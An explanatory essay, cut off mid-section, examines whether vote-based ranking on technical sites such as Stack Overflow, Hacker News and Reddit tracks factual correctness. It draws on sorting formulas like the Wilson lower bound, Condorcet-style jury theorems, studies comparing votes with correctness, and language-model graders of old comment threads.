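# Do Upvotes Track Factual Correctness in Technical Communities?

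## How comments are ranked and how correctness can be measured

Many websites let readers vote comments up or down and use the votes to decide which comments to show first. Examples include Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer technical questions; MathOverflow, where research mathematicians ask each other questions; and the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News. Readers often assume the top comment is correct, but people also vote for reasons other than truth. Technical sites are a good place to study how reliable the top comment is, because people there can often try an answer and see whether it works.

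*Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an answer that recommends node-inspector, a tool for programs that run on Node.js. A commenter warns that node-inspector no longer works with the latest versions of Node.js and suggests another module, node-monkey. The people who upvoted the answer may all have been right when they voted, but their votes remained after the tool stopped working. If the answer is at the top of its page, a reader would have to learn of the problem from that one comment, which the site may not display.

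### Sorting rules

Stack Overflow sorts answers by vote score, the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes, with the highest first. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) already describes this order as the default. Upvoting has always been easier than downvoting. A user who downvotes an answer loses some reputation, the points that users earn for contributions others like. For most of the site's history a user also needed 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote, until Stack Overflow (2025) introduced "free votes" for people who have not yet earned those points. A fair number of readers may therefore have thought an answer with a score of 12 was wrong but not downvoted it.

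The tick beside some answers is a separate signal that marks the accepted answer, the one the asker chose as solving the question. According to the site's help page, *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, the tick means only that the answer worked for the asker, who may never come back to move it when a better answer arrives.

For years, Stack Overflow showed the accepted answer first, whatever its score. In 2021 it tested showing the highest-scoring answer first instead, on questions where the two were different. Half of the users saw the accepted answer first, and 6.9 per cent of them copied from it. The other half saw the highest-scoring answer first, and 11.2 per cent of them copied from it. Both figures are for the answer shown first, so position cannot explain the gap, but users could see the scores and may have trusted the higher-scoring answer for that reason. Stack Overflow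 did not report whether the copied code worked. That September it stopped pinning the accepted answer to the top and let the other sites in its network choose whether to do the same. The mathematics and physics sites dropped the pin, while Super User, a site for general computing questions, kept it.

Askers and voters still disagree often enough that Stack Overflow (2026) has a badge for it. The "Populist" badge goes to the author of a top-scoring answer with more than double the score of an accepted answer that has more than 10 points. In February 2026, 21 people earned one. For answers that go out of date, Stack Overflow also offers a "Trending" sort, which gives recent votes more weight. That might help in cases like node-inspector, but only for readers who select it, since the default sort is still by score.

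Stack Overflow shows at most five comments under an answer, ranked by score and, where scores tie, from oldest to newest. Readers have to click to see the rest. Zhang and colleagues looked at all 32.2 million comments on answers up to September 2017 and found that 87 per cent had a score of 0. Readers could not downvote comments, so 0 was the lowest possible score, and with so many ties the comments were mostly ordered by age. Of the answers with hidden comments, 97.3 per cent had at least one hidden comment with the same score as a visible one. The hidden comments were as informative as the visible ones. A warning posted years after the answer is likely to come last under this rule. Stack Overflow (2025) kept the limit of five when it began testing a new comment design that May. Under the scheme in Stack Overflow's *A new look for comments* (2025), every registered user can vote on comments,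 which may break some of the ties.

Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, brings in age on purpose. Hacker News explains in its FAQ that it divides an item's points by a power of the time since posting, for stories and comments alike, and that user flags, anti-abuse software and moderators also affect the order. For stories, *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) reconstructed the formula as

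(votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8

multiplied by any penalties. A ten-hour-old story with 101 votes then gets 0.45 and a two-hour-old story with 11 votes gets 0.52, so the newer one stands higher. On such a page a reader cannot infer from the order alone even which of two items more people liked.

### The Wilson lower bound

Reddit's "Best" sort deals with a different problem, how to compare comments that have hundreds of votes with comments that have two. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Miller, 2009) explains why the obvious methods fail. Sorting by upvotes minus downvotes ranks an item with 5,500 upvotes and 4,500 downvotes above one with 600 and 400, although a larger share of voters liked the latter. Sorting by the share of upvotes ranks an item with 2 out of 2 above one with 100 out of 101. Miller proposed using a formula that the statistician Edwin B. Wilson published in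 1927.

The idea is to treat the votes as a random sample. Imagine an endless supply of voters, a fixed fraction p of whom would upvote the comment. The site has seen only n of them, and a fraction p̂ of those voted up. Wilson's interval contains every value of p for which the observed p̂ lies within z standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √( p(1 − p)/n )

Solving for the smallest such p gives the lower bound

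L = [ p̂ + z²/2n − z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

and the site sorts comments by L. For 95 per cent confidence z is 1.96. (That is the figure for an interval with two ends. As a floor alone, L then holds with 97.5 per cent confidence.) When every vote is an upvote the formula shrinks to n/(n + z²), so a single upvote gives 1/(1 + 3.84), or 0.21. A comment with one admirer thus starts near the bottom, and it climbs as votes confirm the first impression.

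Reddit's own setting is less strict. The programmer amix (2016), in *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)*, copied out the function, and there z is 1.28, which corresponds to 80 per cent. The choice can change the order:

| Upvotes | Downvotes | Vote score | L at 95% | L at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
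| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 90 | 10 | 80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

At 95 per cent confidence, the comment with 90 upvotes out of 100 ranks above the one with 10 out of 10, but at 80 per cent it ranks slightly below. The third and fourth rows show the example Randall Munroe, the cartoonist behind *xkcd*, used to introduce the method to Reddit's users. In that example, the comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote should rank above the one with 40 and 20, even though its score is lower. Stack Overflow considered the same method in 2009 but kept ranking by plain score. It had fewer answers per question and fewer votes than Reddit, and it worried that users would be confused to see a lower score above a higher one.

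The bound corrects only for small samples. It estimates, from the two vote counts alone, the share of voters who would upvote a comment, and that share need not be high when the comment is true. Suppose 85 per cent of voters like a plausible wrong answer and 60 per cent like the right one. If the votes match those rates exactly, the 95 per cent bounds are 0.64 and 0.39 after 20 votes each, and 0.83 and 0.57 after 1,000 votes each. The wrong answer ranks higher both times, and the extra votes only make that order more secure. The formula also assumes that votes are independent draws, but *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) points out that comments near the top get seen more and so collect more votes.

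Simulations of sorting rules tend to skip this difficulty. In *Comment ranking algorithms* (2020), 240 simulated visitors arrive over a day. A tenth of them write comments and the rest vote, and "great" comments have a high probability of receiving upvotes. This is a fair way to compare how quickly formulas find the comments voters like, but it can't test whether voters like correct comments, because the simulation sets how they vote.

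### What it means for votes to track correctness

A comment is correct if what it asserts is true, or if the solution it offers does what it should. Some questions have no correct answer, and Stack Overflow has let all users ask open-ended questions since February 2026. For other questions, a ranking tracks correctness to the extent that it places correct comments above incorrect ones in the same thread. This can be measured by pairing each correct comment in the thread with each incorrect one and taking the share of pairs in which the correct comment ranks higher. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0.5 on average, and one that places every incorrect comment above every correct one scores 0. A thread whose comments are all correct has no such pairs, so it provides no evidence about whether the ranking tracks correctness.

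People who ask whether upvotes follow the truth may mean this or something else. Someone who reads only the top comment wants to know how often it is right. Someone who filters a large collection of answers, for example by keeping those with a score above 10, wants to know whether higher-scoring answers are more likely to be correct across threads. An invented example with three threads of four comments each, listed in order of score, shows how much the answers to these questions can differ.

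| Thread | Top comment | Next | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (busy) | 90, right | 80, wrong | 70, right | 60, right |
| B (quiet) | 9, wrong | 8, wrong | 7, wrong | 6, right |
| C (in between) | 30, right | 25, wrong | 20, right | 15, right |

The top comment is correct in two of the three threads, but 7 of the 12 comments are correct, so a reader who picked one at random would do nearly as well. Scores track correctness poorly within threads. Nine pairs within threads consist of a correct comment and an incorrect one, and the correct comment ranks higher in only two of them. Across the whole table, however, higher scores do go with correct comments. Three of the four comments with 60 points or more are correct, compared with one of the four with fewer than 10. When every correct comment is paired with every incorrect one regardless of thread, the correct comment has the higher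 score in 23 of 35 pairs.

The reversal comes from thread A, where the question drew both more votes and better comments than the one in thread B. Similar differences in votes occur on real sites. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, the average answer had a score of 2.6, on a page with about 2,200 views. Answers with enough comments for some to be hidden averaged 11.1, on pages with about 6,900 views. A score depends on how many people saw the post as well as on what they thought of it, so a study that pools threads without allowing for this can find that votes track correctness when they don't within each thread. If the busiest threads have the hardest questions, pooling can also hide a relationship that does exist within threads.

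Researchers often use Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how closely two orderings match. A pair of comments in a thread is concordant if both orderings put the same comment ahead, and discordant otherwise. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, an expert might rank the comments of thread A by quality, with the 90-point comment first, then the 70, then the 60, and the wrong one last. This ordering matches the vote ordering on four of the six pairs and differs on two, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

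If the expert marks the comments only as right or wrong, three of the six pairs become ties because both comments are right. Of the other three pairs, one is concordant and two are discordant, which gives a tau of (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. The sign flips, although the thread and votes are unchanged, because the earlier figure also credited the votes for ordering the right comments among themselves. When ties are left out in this way, tau equals twice the tracking share minus one. Versions of tau that keep the ties in the denominator give −0.17 or −0.24 here, and could not reach 1 in this thread even if the wrong comment were ranked last. A modest tau may therefore result from weak agreement or just from coarse marks.

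### Yardsticks for correctness

Measuring whether upvotes track correctness requires a way to judge comments independently of their votes. The most direct way is to have experts mark the comments. Their time is expensive, so samples are small, and they disagree on hard questions. They also have to mark comments without seeing the scores, so that the votes don't influence their judgment. Even then, the experts may come from the same community as the voters. If everyone in a field holds the same mistaken view, the experts' marks will agree with the votes even though both are wrong.

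Researchers can test answers that consist of code by running them. This avoids relying on opinion, but it covers only the cases the researcher thought to test. A program can give the right output on every ordinary input and still have a security flaw, a hidden error that readers won't see in ordinary use. Many answers are also fragments that won't run until somebody adds the missing lines, so the result depends partly on those additions. Answers can also become outdated. For example, one that recommends node-inspector can pass on an old version of Node.js and fail on a new one.

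Some comments make predictions, which can be checked against later events. In December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used a language model to check comments from the Hacker News front pages of December 2015, covering 30 articles a day for 31 days. *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025) describes the method. A program sent each article and its full comment thread to GPT 5.1 Thinking, with instructions to find out what had happened to the topic since, name the most prescient and most wrong comments, and grade individual commenters from A+ to F. The 930 requests took about an hour and cost about $58. On the results site, *HN Time Capsule* (2025), Karpathy ranked commenters by average grade in a "Hall of Fame".

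Karpathy graded people and did not compare the grades with votes, so his exercise doesn't show whether the comments that Hacker News readers upvoted in 2015 were the ones that turned out right. Someone could test this with much the same tools by having the model grade each comment separately, with the author's name and thread position removed, and then comparing pairs of comments within each thread. But hindsight is no help in judging most technical comments, because they predict nothing. Luck also affects whether a forecast comes true, so grades are useful mainly when averaged over many predictions.

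The exercise also used a language model as the judge, a method that doesn't require waiting ten years. A model can grade any comment in any field, at about six cents a thread in Karpathy's case. But it can be wrong about the facts, and it may favour long or confident comments, as voters may too. If its training text included the same threads, its grades may partly reflect which answers people upvoted, which would make agreement between the model and the votes partly circular. The usual check is to have experts grade a sample without seeing the model's grades and report how often the two agree. Karpathy spent a few hours browsing the results but reported no such comparison.

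## Why a majority can be more reliable than its members

Readers may have good reason to trust an answer that many voters liked, even if they think little of the average voter. The argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who worked out in 1785 how likely a jury is to reach the correct verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) surveys the many theorems that followed, most of which are attempts to fix Condorcet's premises while keeping his idea. Comment pages meet some of those premises but badly fail others.

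### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's jury chooses between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Every juror has the same competence, the probability c of judging correctly, and c is above one half. The votes are independent, so that given the truth, one juror's error makes another's no more likely. Each juror also votes sincerely, for the option he or she believes correct. The majority of an odd number n of jurors is right whenever more than half of them are, which happens with probability

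M(n) = Σ [ n! / (k!(n − k)!) ] c^k (1 − c)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

With three jurors, each with a competence of 0.6, all three are right 21.6 per cent of the time (0.6 cubed) and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent of the time (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4). The majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time, slightly more often than any one member. The table gives the figures for larger groups. List and Goodin (2001) calculated the values for 0.6 and 0.51 in *Epistemic Democracy*, and each value for 0.4 is 100 per cent minus the corresponding value for 0.6.

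| Competence | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 75% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 25% | 2% | almost 0% |

A majority can be more reliable than its members because of the law of large numbers. Among 11 voters with competence 0.6, the average number of correct votes is 6.6, and two fewer than that is enough to lose the majority. Among 101 voters the average is about 61, and the majority fails only if the number of correct votes drops to 50 or below, about two standard deviations below the average. The same law makes a majority less reliable than its members when they are more often wrong than right. One voter with competence 0.4 picks the correct option 40 per cent of the time, but a majority of 101 such voters picks it only 2 per cent of the time, because a larger sample is more likely to reflect their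 tendency to choose the wrong option.

A reader of a comment page arrives after the voting and sees a count. Suppose each upvote means "this is correct" and each downvote means "this is incorrect". If the comment is correct, an upvote has probability c and a downvote 1 − c, and if it is incorrect the two probabilities swap. Each upvote therefore multiplies the odds that the comment is correct by c/(1 − c), each downvote divides them by the same number, and opposite votes cancel:

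odds after the votes = odds before × ( c/(1 − c) )^(upvotes − downvotes)

List's *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* confirms that in Condorcet's model, the probability that the majority is correct depends only on the margin (here, the vote score), the jurors' competence and the prior probability, not on the size of the jury or the proportion in favour. For a comment that starts at even odds, with voters of competence 0.6, a score of 10 raises the probability of correctness to 98 per cent, whether the votes were 10 to 0 or 510 to 500.

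This supports Stack Overflow's plain score, which Miller criticised for ignoring the share of upvotes, only if c is known beforehand and is the same for every comment. Of 1,010 voters with competence 0.6, about 606 would upvote a correct comment and about 404 an incorrect one, so a split of 510 to 500 would practically never occur. A reader who sees one should conclude that the voters could hardly tell whether the comment was correct. Lopsided votes are ambiguous in another way. Goodin and the philosopher David Estlund pointed out in a 2004 article that a large vote that splits 60 to 40 implies an average competence of either 0.60 or 0.40, and you can't tell which from the tally alone.

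### Unequal voters, and readers who stay out

Comment voters differ in skill. Owen, Grofman and Feld, in *Proving a distribution free generalization of Condorcet*, replaced the assumption of equal competence with the group's average competence, and showed that a very large crowd is still almost certain to be right if that average stays above one half. The theorem's other claim, that a larger group always beats a smaller one, depends on equal competence. For example, a majority vote among five readers who are each right 90 per cent of the time can become less reliable when ten weaker readers join them.

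| Who votes | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 5 readers with competence 0.9 | 99% |
| The same 5, plus 10 with competence 0.6 | 96% |
| The same 5, plus 10 with competence 0.5 | 88% |
| The same 5, plus 10 with competence 0.4 | 72% |

Even newcomers who do better than chance lower the group's reliability here. More voters can make up for less skill, but it takes about 40 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time to match a single reader who is right 90 per cent of the time. A site that knew who the skilled readers were could give their votes more weight, but Stack Overflow counts every vote equally. Its free votes for people with little reputation have presumably brought in less experienced voters, who improve reliability only if there are enough of them or if they judge nearly as well as the regulars.

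Weaker readers can also solve the problem by not voting. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *The Swing Voter's Curse* (1995) shows why a voter who wants the right outcome may prefer to abstain even when voting costs nothing. In its example, an electorate chooses between the status quo and an alternative whose cost is either high or low. Everyone prefers the alternative if its cost is low and the status quo otherwise. At least one voter knows the cost. The rest know only that it is high with probability 0.9, so the status quo looks like the obvious choice.

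Suppose all the uninformed voters choose the status quo. One of their votes can change the result only if somebody else voted for the alternative, and only informed voters who know that the cost is low would do that. So an uninformed vote for the status quo matters only when it is a mistake. If all the uninformed voters switched to the alternative, then by the same reasoning each would do better to switch back. Abstaining solves the problem by leaving the decision to the informed voters. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove more generally that an uninformed, non-partisan voter who is indifferent between the two candidates does strictly better by abstaining.

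Their full model also includes partisans, who vote for the same candidate whatever the facts. In a large election, some uninformed independents vote against the side with more partisans, to cancel the surplus, and the others abstain. The winner is almost always the candidate a fully informed electorate would have chosen. *The Swing Voters Curse in the Laboratory*, by Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, reports an experiment that varied the share of partisans and the prior odds, and the results supported these predictions. The argument also holds without a sharp line between the informed and the uninformed. In *Aggregating Information by Voting*, expertise is a matter of degree and every citizen leans towards one option, yet many abstain.

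Most Stack Overflow readers seem to abstain, judging by how low the average answer's score is relative to its page views. This would make rankings more reliable if the people who voted were the ones who knew the answer. But in the model, uninformed voters know they are uninformed, and nobody is both confident and mistaken. On a real site, someone who learned a technique that has since stopped working has no reason to abstain. Abstention therefore removes the votes of readers who know they are ignorant, but not those of the mistaken voters who bring competence below one half.

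Reasoning about when one's vote matters can also undermine sincere voting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a juror on a panel of nine believes the defendant guilty but reasons that her vote counts only if the other eight split 4 to 4. In that case four competent colleagues think the defendant innocent, so she votes to acquit. If everyone reasoned like this, the jury would acquit unanimously even though every member believed in guilt. Few people make such calculations when voting on comments, and in a large crowd the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a slight wish to express one's honest opinion outweighs any such strategy. A milder version could occur on a site that displays scores, where a reader might downvote a sound answer because 300 points seems too many. Anyone who counts that downvote as a judgement that the answer is wrong will misread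 it.

### Several answers, and a separate vote on each

A question on Stack Overflow often has more than two answers. List and Goodin extended the theorem to this case, where each voter chooses one of several options and the option with the most votes wins. Their version requires only that each voter be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, so competence can be below one half.

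How errors are spread matters as much as how many there are. When voters choose the correct option 40 per cent of the time and there is only one wrong option, a group of 101 gets it right 2 per cent of the time. When the other 60 per cent is divided among three wrong options in shares of 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the correct one comes first 87 per cent of the time. Individual voters are equally accurate in both cases, but in the second their wrong votes are split. Shares of 40, 35 and 25 per cent bring the figure down to 69 per cent, because one wrong option is nearly as popular as the right one. If a common misconception attracts even slightly more voters than the truth does, larger crowds are more likely to choose it.

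Readers of a comment page, though, can vote any number of comments up or down and skip the rest, rather than having to choose one. The simplest way to apply Condorcet's theorem is to treat the votes on each comment as a separate decision about whether it is correct. This exposes a problem with defining competence as an average. If voters upvote everything on a site where 70 per cent of comments are correct, each of them judges 70 per cent of comments correctly, but their votes carry no information about which comments are correct. The theorem fails for these voters because, on any given comment, they are all right or all wrong together. Most of the literature uses a version that avoids this problem by requiring competence above one half for correct comments and, separately, for incorrect ones.

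Ranking by score can place correct comments above incorrect ones even when most voters upvote both. Suppose everyone votes on every comment, upvoting 90 per cent of the time when it is correct and 70 per cent of the time when it is incorrect, and downvoting otherwise. Incorrect comments then win large majorities, so a positive score is not enough to identify a correct one. But after 101 votes, a correct comment averages a score of about 81 and an incorrect one about 40, so the correct comment nearly always ranks higher. The ranking tracks correctness as long as voters upvote the correct comments in a thread more often than the incorrect ones, and it fails when an incorrect comment is unusually persuasive.

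Correct comments can also be unusually unpersuasive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses "incredible truths", claims so specific that competent people seldom recognise them as true. Suppose that one in ten surprising diagnoses of a software bug is correct, and that voters reject 95 per cent of the incorrect ones but also 70 per cent of the correct ones. Voters then judge 88.5 per cent of the diagnoses correctly, yet a large crowd will vote down practically every correct one. Correct surprising diagnoses still attract more upvotes than incorrect ones (30 per cent against 5), so they may rank above them. But a familiar, mistaken diagnosis in the same thread is likely to rank above the correct one.

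Many answers are neither simply right nor simply wrong. A theorem from Morreau (2021), described in the encyclopedia, covers such cases by letting each voter assign a grade and taking the median. A voter's bias is the difference between the probability of grading too high and the probability of grading too low. If grades are independent and the bias is smaller than the probability of the correct grade, the median's reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, suppose an answer deserves the middle of three grades, and 30 per cent of voters grade it correctly, 40 per cent too high and 30 per cent too low. The bias is 10 points, and the median is correct even though 70 per cent of voters are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If an answer deserves the top grade, voters can err only by grading too low, so the condition becomes Condorcet's requirement that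 each voter be right with a probability of more than one half. Upvotes and downvotes resemble a coarse grading scale, but a vote score adds them up instead of taking the median, so a thousand readers who thought an answer merely decent can lift it above one that a hundred readers thought excellent.

### Readers who learned from the same documentation

Votes can be dependent even when nobody sees anyone else's. Secret ballots stop voters from copying each other, which visible scores on a comment page make easy, but they don't remove outside influences that reach all the voters. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, describe an innocent person whose hair the wind carries to a crime scene. Every juror sees the hair and may draw the same wrong conclusion without talking to the others. Someone who knew the defendant was innocent and learned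 that the first ten jurors had voted guilty would expect the eleventh to do the same. In Condorcet's model, the first ten votes would not help that person predict the eleventh.

Dietrich and List therefore put a step between the truth and the votes. The truth affects the evidence, and the evidence affects the jurors, who have no other access to the truth. Given the evidence, their votes are independent. Competence now means the probability that a juror reads the evidence as an ideal observer would, and it is above one half. The evidence is misleading if even the ideal observer would draw the wrong conclusion from it. Let q be the probability that it is not misleading. In the simple case where q and the competence c are constant, the majority is right with probability

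q × M(n) + (1 − q) × (1 − M(n))

where M(n) is Condorcet's figure. Large crowds read the evidence almost perfectly, so M(n) approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches q. Additional voters remove errors of interpretation and do nothing about errors in the evidence. Earlier models of dependent votes, in which some jurors follow an opinion leader, usually kept Condorcet's limit of certainty and only slowed the approach to it. Here the limit itself is lower.

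The documentation of a software library is shared evidence of this kind. Suppose that it is out of date on one question in five, that every voter learned from it, and that each interprets it correctly with probability 0.6. A single reader is right 56 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 readers 65 per cent and a majority of 101 readers 79 per cent. Even a much larger crowd cannot be right more than 80 per cent of the time. On the questions where the documentation is out of date, a majority of 101 readers chooses the wrong answer 98 per cent of the time.

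Better readers don't help on questions where the documentation is wrong. Someone who interprets the documentation correctly 90 per cent of the time will answer those questions wrongly 90 per cent of the time, whereas a careless reader will sometimes misread it and happen to be right. Agreement among skilled people who studied the same source is mostly evidence about what the source contains.

The limit also affects what a reader can infer from a score. The table compares voters who are independent in Condorcet's sense with voters who share the library's documentation. It assumes even prior odds and a competence of 0.6.

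| Vote score | Probability correct, independent voters | Probability correct, shared documentation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 56% |
| 3 | 77% | 66% |
| 5 | 88% | 73% |
| 10 | 98% | 79% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 80% |

In the right-hand column, nearly all the information comes from the first ten points. Dietrich and List argue that in a criminal trial, if the evidence can't provide the 95 per cent confidence the law requires, a unanimous jury of ten million can't either. Similarly, an answer with 400 points may deserve no more trust than one with 15. One reader who has read the library's source code, or tried the answer on the current version, can add more information than the next hundred who only remember the manual.

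Mathematics is a special case because a proof contains everything needed to check it. But voters on MathOverflow can still share a tempting wrong intuition or overlook the same gap in an argument. The majority's reliability is then limited by how often the question misleads people with their training.

### Can competence and independence hold together?

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are right more than half the time and that their votes are independent. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich, 2008) shows that the usual arguments for these two assumptions concern different probabilities, so they don't jointly justify applying the theorem. On technical sites, voters are plausibly right more than half the time across questions in general. Their votes are plausibly independent once we hold fixed everything that affects them all, such as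 the documentation, the wording of the question and the software version.

For one particular question, with the shared influences held fixed, it is reasonable to assume that voters are independent. But each voter's chance of being right on that question may be close to 1 or close to 0, depending on whether its circumstances are misleading, and nobody can find out which without already knowing the answer. For questions drawn at random from some class, voters are plausibly right more often than wrong, but they are not independent, because one voter's error is a sign that the question is misleading and that others are getting it wrong too.

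The objection matters because large crowds can do worse than small ones. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) gives an example. Half of all problems are easy, and each voter is right on them with probability 0.99. The other half are difficult, and each voter is right on them with probability 0.49. A large majority is right on practically every easy problem, but on the difficult ones it is more likely to be wrong as the crowd grows. Overall, a single voter is right 74 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 voters about 71 per cent, and a majority of 1,001 about 63 per cent. The limit is 50 per cent.

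They reply by weakening the competence premise. Competence may fall below one half on some problems, provided that a competence of 0.6 is at least as common as 0.4, 0.51 at least as common as 0.49, and so on for every pair equally far from one half. (The example breaks this rule, since voters often have a competence of 0.49 and never 0.51.) Under this condition, larger groups are at least as reliable as smaller ones, but never infallible. As groups grow, their reliability approaches the share of problems that are easy, meaning that competence is above one half, plus half the share of problems on which it is exactly one half. If 80 per cent of problems are easy and the rest difficult, a huge crowd is right 80 per cent of the time.

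Comment voters may not satisfy the weaker premise, though this is an empirical question. People post on Stack Overflow when something has stumped them, so the site's questions are not a random sample of programming problems and may include a disproportionate number of misleading ones. Dietrich argues that persistent incompetence is unstable, because people who notice that they are usually wrong can reverse their judgements. But someone who upvotes insecure code that runs without errors may never learn that they were wrong.

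Another reply concerns the uncertainty of an observer, who can treat the voters as interchangeable if they know nothing that distinguishes them. Krishna Ladha proved in 1993 that, under some further technical conditions, such an observer should trust a majority more than an individual, though the observer does not become certain as the group grows. Most readers of a comment page are in this position, since they know neither the voters nor how hard the question is. Their trust in the majority may be reasonable but still misplaced on a particular thread.

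Discussion can turn a difficult problem into an easy one. Many theorists have worried that jurors who deliberate lose their independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that jurors can still be independent if the influences they share, including the discussion, are counted as part of the problem, and that exchanging information usually makes them more competent. For example, a comment warning that an answer fails on the latest version makes the problem easier for later voters who see it.

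The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one possible exception to the dilemma. If each voter produces fresh evidence, as when several doctors run separate tests on a patient, a larger group has more information, not just more interpretations of the same information, and Condorcet's original conclusion may nearly hold. Programmers who run an answer's code on their own machines come close to this. But separate tests can share a fault. Something in the patient's physiology can spoil every doctor's test, and programmers who all try ordinary inputs will all miss an error that appears only on unusual ones.

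## Technical answers: errors readers can see and errors they miss

A programmer who finds an answer on Stack Overflow can usually test it by running the code. If the code crashes, the programmer knows within a minute that something is wrong, even if they don't understand why. People who disagree about a tax policy have no comparable test. This difference is the main reason to expect votes to track correctness better on technical sites than elsewhere. Testing an answer takes much less knowledge than judging it by reading, so voters who can test answers are more likely to be right more than half the time, as Condorcet's theorem requires.

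A test helps readers more when it is easy to run and when wrong answers fail it. Someone who wants a command that lists the largest files in a folder can try each suggestion in seconds, but someone who asks why a database slows down under ten thousand simultaneous users can't easily recreate that load. In mathematics, trying a few numbers in a proposed formula exposes most wrong formulas but doesn't prove a right one. Checking a proof means following every step, which may take an afternoon.

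Many voters probably don't test the code at all. Suppose that 100 people vote up or down on each of four answers. The first answer works and the second crashes. Voters who run the code upvote the first 95 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent of the time. Those who only read it upvote the first 60 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent of the time. The third answer has a hidden error, but it runs normally and looks as good as the first, so both groups upvote it at the same rates. The fourth has the same error but is shorter and simpler, which raises its share of upvotes to 97 per cent among testers and 70 per cent among the rest.

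| Answer | Vote score if 30 of 100 voters test | Vote score if 60 of 100 test |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 41 | 62 |
| Crashes when run | −27 | −54 |
| Hidden error | 41 | 62 |
| Hidden error, simpler code | 56 | 72 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. Adding testers widens the gap between the correct answer and the one that crashes from 68 points to 116. It doesn't change the gap between the correct answer and the one with a hidden error, which is simpler and still ranks first.

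### Signs that votes reward sound answers

Few studies compare votes on technical answers with independent checks of their correctness, and there is even less direct evidence for MathOverflow and its sister site Math Stack Exchange, which takes mathematics questions at any level. Researchers mostly use a stand-in for correctness, usually the accepted answer.

Votes do fairly well on that measure. *ColdRoute* (2018), a paper about matching new questions to people who can answer them, examined eight large sites in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. About 70 per cent of accepted answers had the highest vote score in their thread, about 85 per cent were in the top two and about 95 per cent were in the top three. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since a random pick between two answers would match the asker's choice half the time.

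*The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) reports a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between an answer's score and its acceptance. This is probably compatible with the accepted answer usually having the highest score in its own thread, because scores differ enormously between busy and quiet threads, which can make the correlation over all answers low. A more serious problem is that users become more likely to vote for an answer once the asker has accepted it, although its quality hasn't changed. Votes and acceptance would therefore agree to some extent even if neither had anything to do with correctness.

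Another approach is to ask whether people who know more get more votes. *Using digital traces to analyze software work* (2025) measured users' expertise in a skill by the number of questions they had answered that involved it. The analysis covered only the first answer to each question, because people tend to post a second answer only when they think they can improve on the first. A user with 10 per cent more expertise was 0.1 percentage points more likely to write the top-voted answer and received 0.14 per cent more votes. If the same relationship holds over a wider range, a user with twice the expertise gets only about 1 per cent more votes. This gives some support to the idea that votes track correctness on technical questions, but the effect is too small to give much reason to trust a ranking. The measure would also rate someone who had answered many questions badly as an expert.

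Any reader can find a dead link by clicking it. *Broken External Links on Stack Overflow* (2020) reports that 40.5 per cent of answers with broken links had the lowest score in their thread, and concludes that viewers vote for answers whose links work. The figure is not enough to support that conclusion. In a thread with two answers, each would score lower half the time by chance alone, so 40.5 per cent means little without the number of answers per thread. A link can also break years after most of the votes were cast, in which case the break can't have influenced those votes.

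Language models could make direct tests much easier, because a model can check thousands of answers that no expert has time to read. *UQ* (2025) tried such a checker on questions that nobody had solved. Models of that time attempted the questions, and the checker decided which answers to pass. Human experts, and in some cases the people who had asked the questions, then judged the answers that passed. They could reach a verdict on 91 of the 144 questions and confirmed correct answers to 10, six of which were in mathematics.

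When a model checks answers, the share of the answers it passes that are correct depends on how many were correct to begin with. Suppose a checker passes 90 per cent of correct answers and 15 per cent of incorrect ones. If models answer 1,000 unsolved questions and get 20 right, the checker passes 18 correct answers and 147 incorrect ones, so 11 per cent of the answers it passes are correct. If the same checker is given 1,000 answers from ordinary threads, 800 of them correct, it passes 720 correct answers and 30 incorrect ones, so 96 per cent of the answers it passes are correct. Experts checking a model should therefore mark a sample from the same kind of thread as the votes under study.

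### Code that runs and is still insecure

Java programmers often encounter a hidden error when their program connects to a server over TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser (an older version was called SSL). The server presents a certificate, a signed file identifying its owner. The program checks that an authority it trusts signed the certificate and that the name on it matches the server's address. If either check fails, Java raises an error and ends the connection. This often happens for harmless reasons, such as a company signing the certificate of its own test server.

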